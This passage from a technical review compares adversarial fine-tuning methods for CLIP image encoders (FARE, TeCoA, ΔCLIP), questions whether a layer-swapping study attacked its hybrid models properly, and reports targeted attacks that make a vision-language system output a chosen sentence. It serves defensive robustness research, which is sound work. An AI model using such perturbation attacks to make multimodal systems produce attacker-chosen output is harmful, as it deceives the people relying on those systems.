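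The cause of the accuracy drops is easier to isolate with FARE. When ε is zero, its loss is $\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$, which is already zero before fine-tuning begins, so training leaves the encoder essentially unchanged whatever images are used. FARE's accuracy drops, including the 30-point drop on ImageNet-A, therefore come from training against perturbations. The choice of images still affects where accuracy drops, because the loss keeps the embeddings of ImageNet photographs in place but doesn't directly constrain those of satellite images.

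Labels probably explain much of the difference between the methods. FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training sizes, averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. This advantage does not depend on using ImageNet. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller CLIP on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and FARE again has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on nearly every test.

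### Changes in the first layers

To find where in the encoder these changes occur, *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions fine-tuned by FARE and TeCoA.

A Vision Transformer begins with an embedding layer, which applies a set of small filters to each patch of the image, followed by a series of blocks, each with its own attention module. The team measured how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The first block of the fine-tuned encoders resembled no layer of ordinary CLIP. The early blocks of ordinary CLIP were most similar to the third to sixth blocks of the fine-tuned encoders, so the detection of edges and textures, which usually happens in early layers, may have moved to later ones.

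The team then built hybrids by replacing ordinary CLIP's layers with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards. They tested each hybrid on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, at ε = 4/255:

| Parts taken from FARE | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Embedding layer | 55.0% |
| Embedding layer and first attention module | 80.7% |

Replacing the remaining layers added little robustness. The pattern was the same with TeCoA's layers and on four other datasets. Nie and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness is in the first layers, where they describe two changes.

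One change is that the embedding layer becomes a low-pass filter. Its filters respond more strongly than the original CLIP's to broad areas of light and dark, and the same or less to fine patterns. This should weaken many perturbations before they reach the rest of the network. The same team had earlier found that an attack limited to low frequencies needed a much larger perturbation to do the same damage.

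Adversarial training also makes the first attention module produce almost the same output for every picture. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random pictures was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. A module whose output barely depends on the picture cannot pass on much of a perturbation. Information about the picture still reaches later blocks because each block adds its attention output to its input.

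The fine-tuned module also attends mostly to bright, blank regions. Nie and colleagues suggest that these regions absorb perturbations because their pixel values are near the maximum of 255. This can only be part of the reason, because an attacker who can't brighten a white pixel can still darken it by the full 4/255.

Changing the deeper layers mainly did harm. Clean accuracy on flowers, food and cars kept falling as Nie and colleagues replaced more of the middle and later layers. These layers combine visual details into objects, and the team thinks fine-tuning fits them too closely to the objects in ImageNet.

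### Were the hybrids attacked properly?

The paper reports robust accuracies under AutoAttack but does not state whether new perturbations were computed for each hybrid. Each replacement creates a different network, so a fair test needs a fresh attack. If perturbations made for ordinary CLIP were reused, a hybrid could score well just because it responds differently from CLIP.

The paper's results for complete models give reason for doubt. Over 16 datasets, its FARE model loses only 3.4 points under attack at 4/255, falling from 56.2% to 52.8%. By Schlarmann and colleagues' figures, a FARE model trained at the same ε lost an average of 28.7 points on 12 of those datasets. Even if it lost nothing on the other four, its average loss over all 16 would be 21.5 points.

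Accuracy also barely changes with the size of the perturbation. Under PGD, Nie and colleagues report 54.5% for FARE at 1/255 and 53.7% at 4/255. A thorough attack should do much more damage when the perturbation can be four times as large.

Perturbations reused from attacks on other systems would produce this pattern. Schlarmann and colleagues took images made to fool systems with the original CLIP and gave them to LLaVA with a FARE encoder, which captioned them as well as clean images. Attacks of the same size made directly against LLaVA with FARE cut its caption score from 102.4 to 40.9.

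The defence based on these findings raises the same doubt. It keeps CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the image slightly and replaces most or all of the first attention module's output with a fixed pattern. According to the paper, the blur alone raises robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0.0% to 57.5%. But an attacker can compute gradients through a fixed blur as easily as through any other layer, and the network behind it is still vulnerable.

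The figures of 55.0% and 80.7% are therefore weak evidence about which parts of the model make it robust. They may only show that changing the first layers disrupts perturbations designed for CLIP. The findings on low-pass filters, the nearly constant attention output and the loss of clean accuracy from deeper layers are more reliable, because those measurements involved no attack.

### Adversarial training on web images

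The fine-tuning experiments leave open whether the two kinds of robustness conflict or whether two passes through ImageNet are a poor way to combine them. Wang and colleagues tested this by using adversarial training throughout CLIP's training on web images. Their model, ΔCLIP, learns to match captions to attacked pictures:

$$
\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{x_i+\delta_i\},\{t_i\}\big),
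$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the usual contrastive loss over a batch of images $x_i$ and captions $t_i$. The attacker tries to make each picture match the wrong captions. The text encoder learned from clean data beforehand and stayed fixed.

To limit the cost, the team started with small pictures and weak attacks:

| Stage | Picture size | PGD steps | ε | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
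| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The pictures came from DataComp-1B. The results below compare ΔCLIP with two undefended models (OpenAI's largest and a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million LAION pairs) and with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. The attacks were the two that Schlarmann and colleagues used, at ε = 4/255, on 1,000 images per test set.

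| Test set | OpenAI, clean | LAION, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 23.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 59.6% | 68.3% | 30.9% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 59.9% | 63.3% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.5% | 46.1% | 2.6% | 21.6% |

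OpenAI's model scores zero on all six sets under the same attack. ΔCLIP is more accurate than that model on the clean renditions in ImageNet-R, and it still classifies 81.5% of them correctly under attack. The ResNet-101 gets 37.7% on ImageNet-R without any attack. One model can therefore be highly robust to both natural distribution shift and adversarial perturbation, at least for renditions.

This rules out a general conflict between them, but it doesn't show that adversarial training improved ΔCLIP on renditions. ΔCLIP, a ViT-H/14, is larger than OpenAI's model and was trained on different images. Half of its captions were synthetic, and it also learned to generate captions. Wang and colleagues do not report results for the same model trained on the same data without attacks, so the training data, DataComp-1B, may account for the high scores on sketches and renditions.

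The missing comparison also makes the lower scores hard to interpret. ΔCLIP is 31 points behind OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, but the undefended LAION model is equally far behind. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give good results on this set. Still, ΔCLIP is larger than the LAION model and was trained on better-filtered data, so one would expect it to score higher. Adversarial training may therefore have reduced its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

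Outside the ImageNet family, training on varied images avoided most of the damage that fine-tuning had done. ΔCLIP identifies the car model in 91.7% of clean pictures and 88.0% of attacked ones, compared with 12.7% of attacked ones for FARE. Satellite images are an exception. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP scores 37.8% on clean pictures and 5.0% under attack, while both undefended models score above 61% on clean pictures. Overfitting to ImageNet cannot explain this loss. Satellite pictures may be too rare in the web data, or recognising types of land may depend on fine textures that adversarial training suppresses.

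Perturbations that fool an adversarially trained CLIP model also look different from those that fool ordinary CLIP. Wang and colleagues connected ΔCLIP to a language model, trained the whole system against attacks, and then tried to make it produce a sentence of their choice. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the most robust version produced the sentence in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 100% for a system with ordinary CLIP. Some of the perturbed images contained partly legible pieces of the target sentence, although the attack was not designed to draw text.
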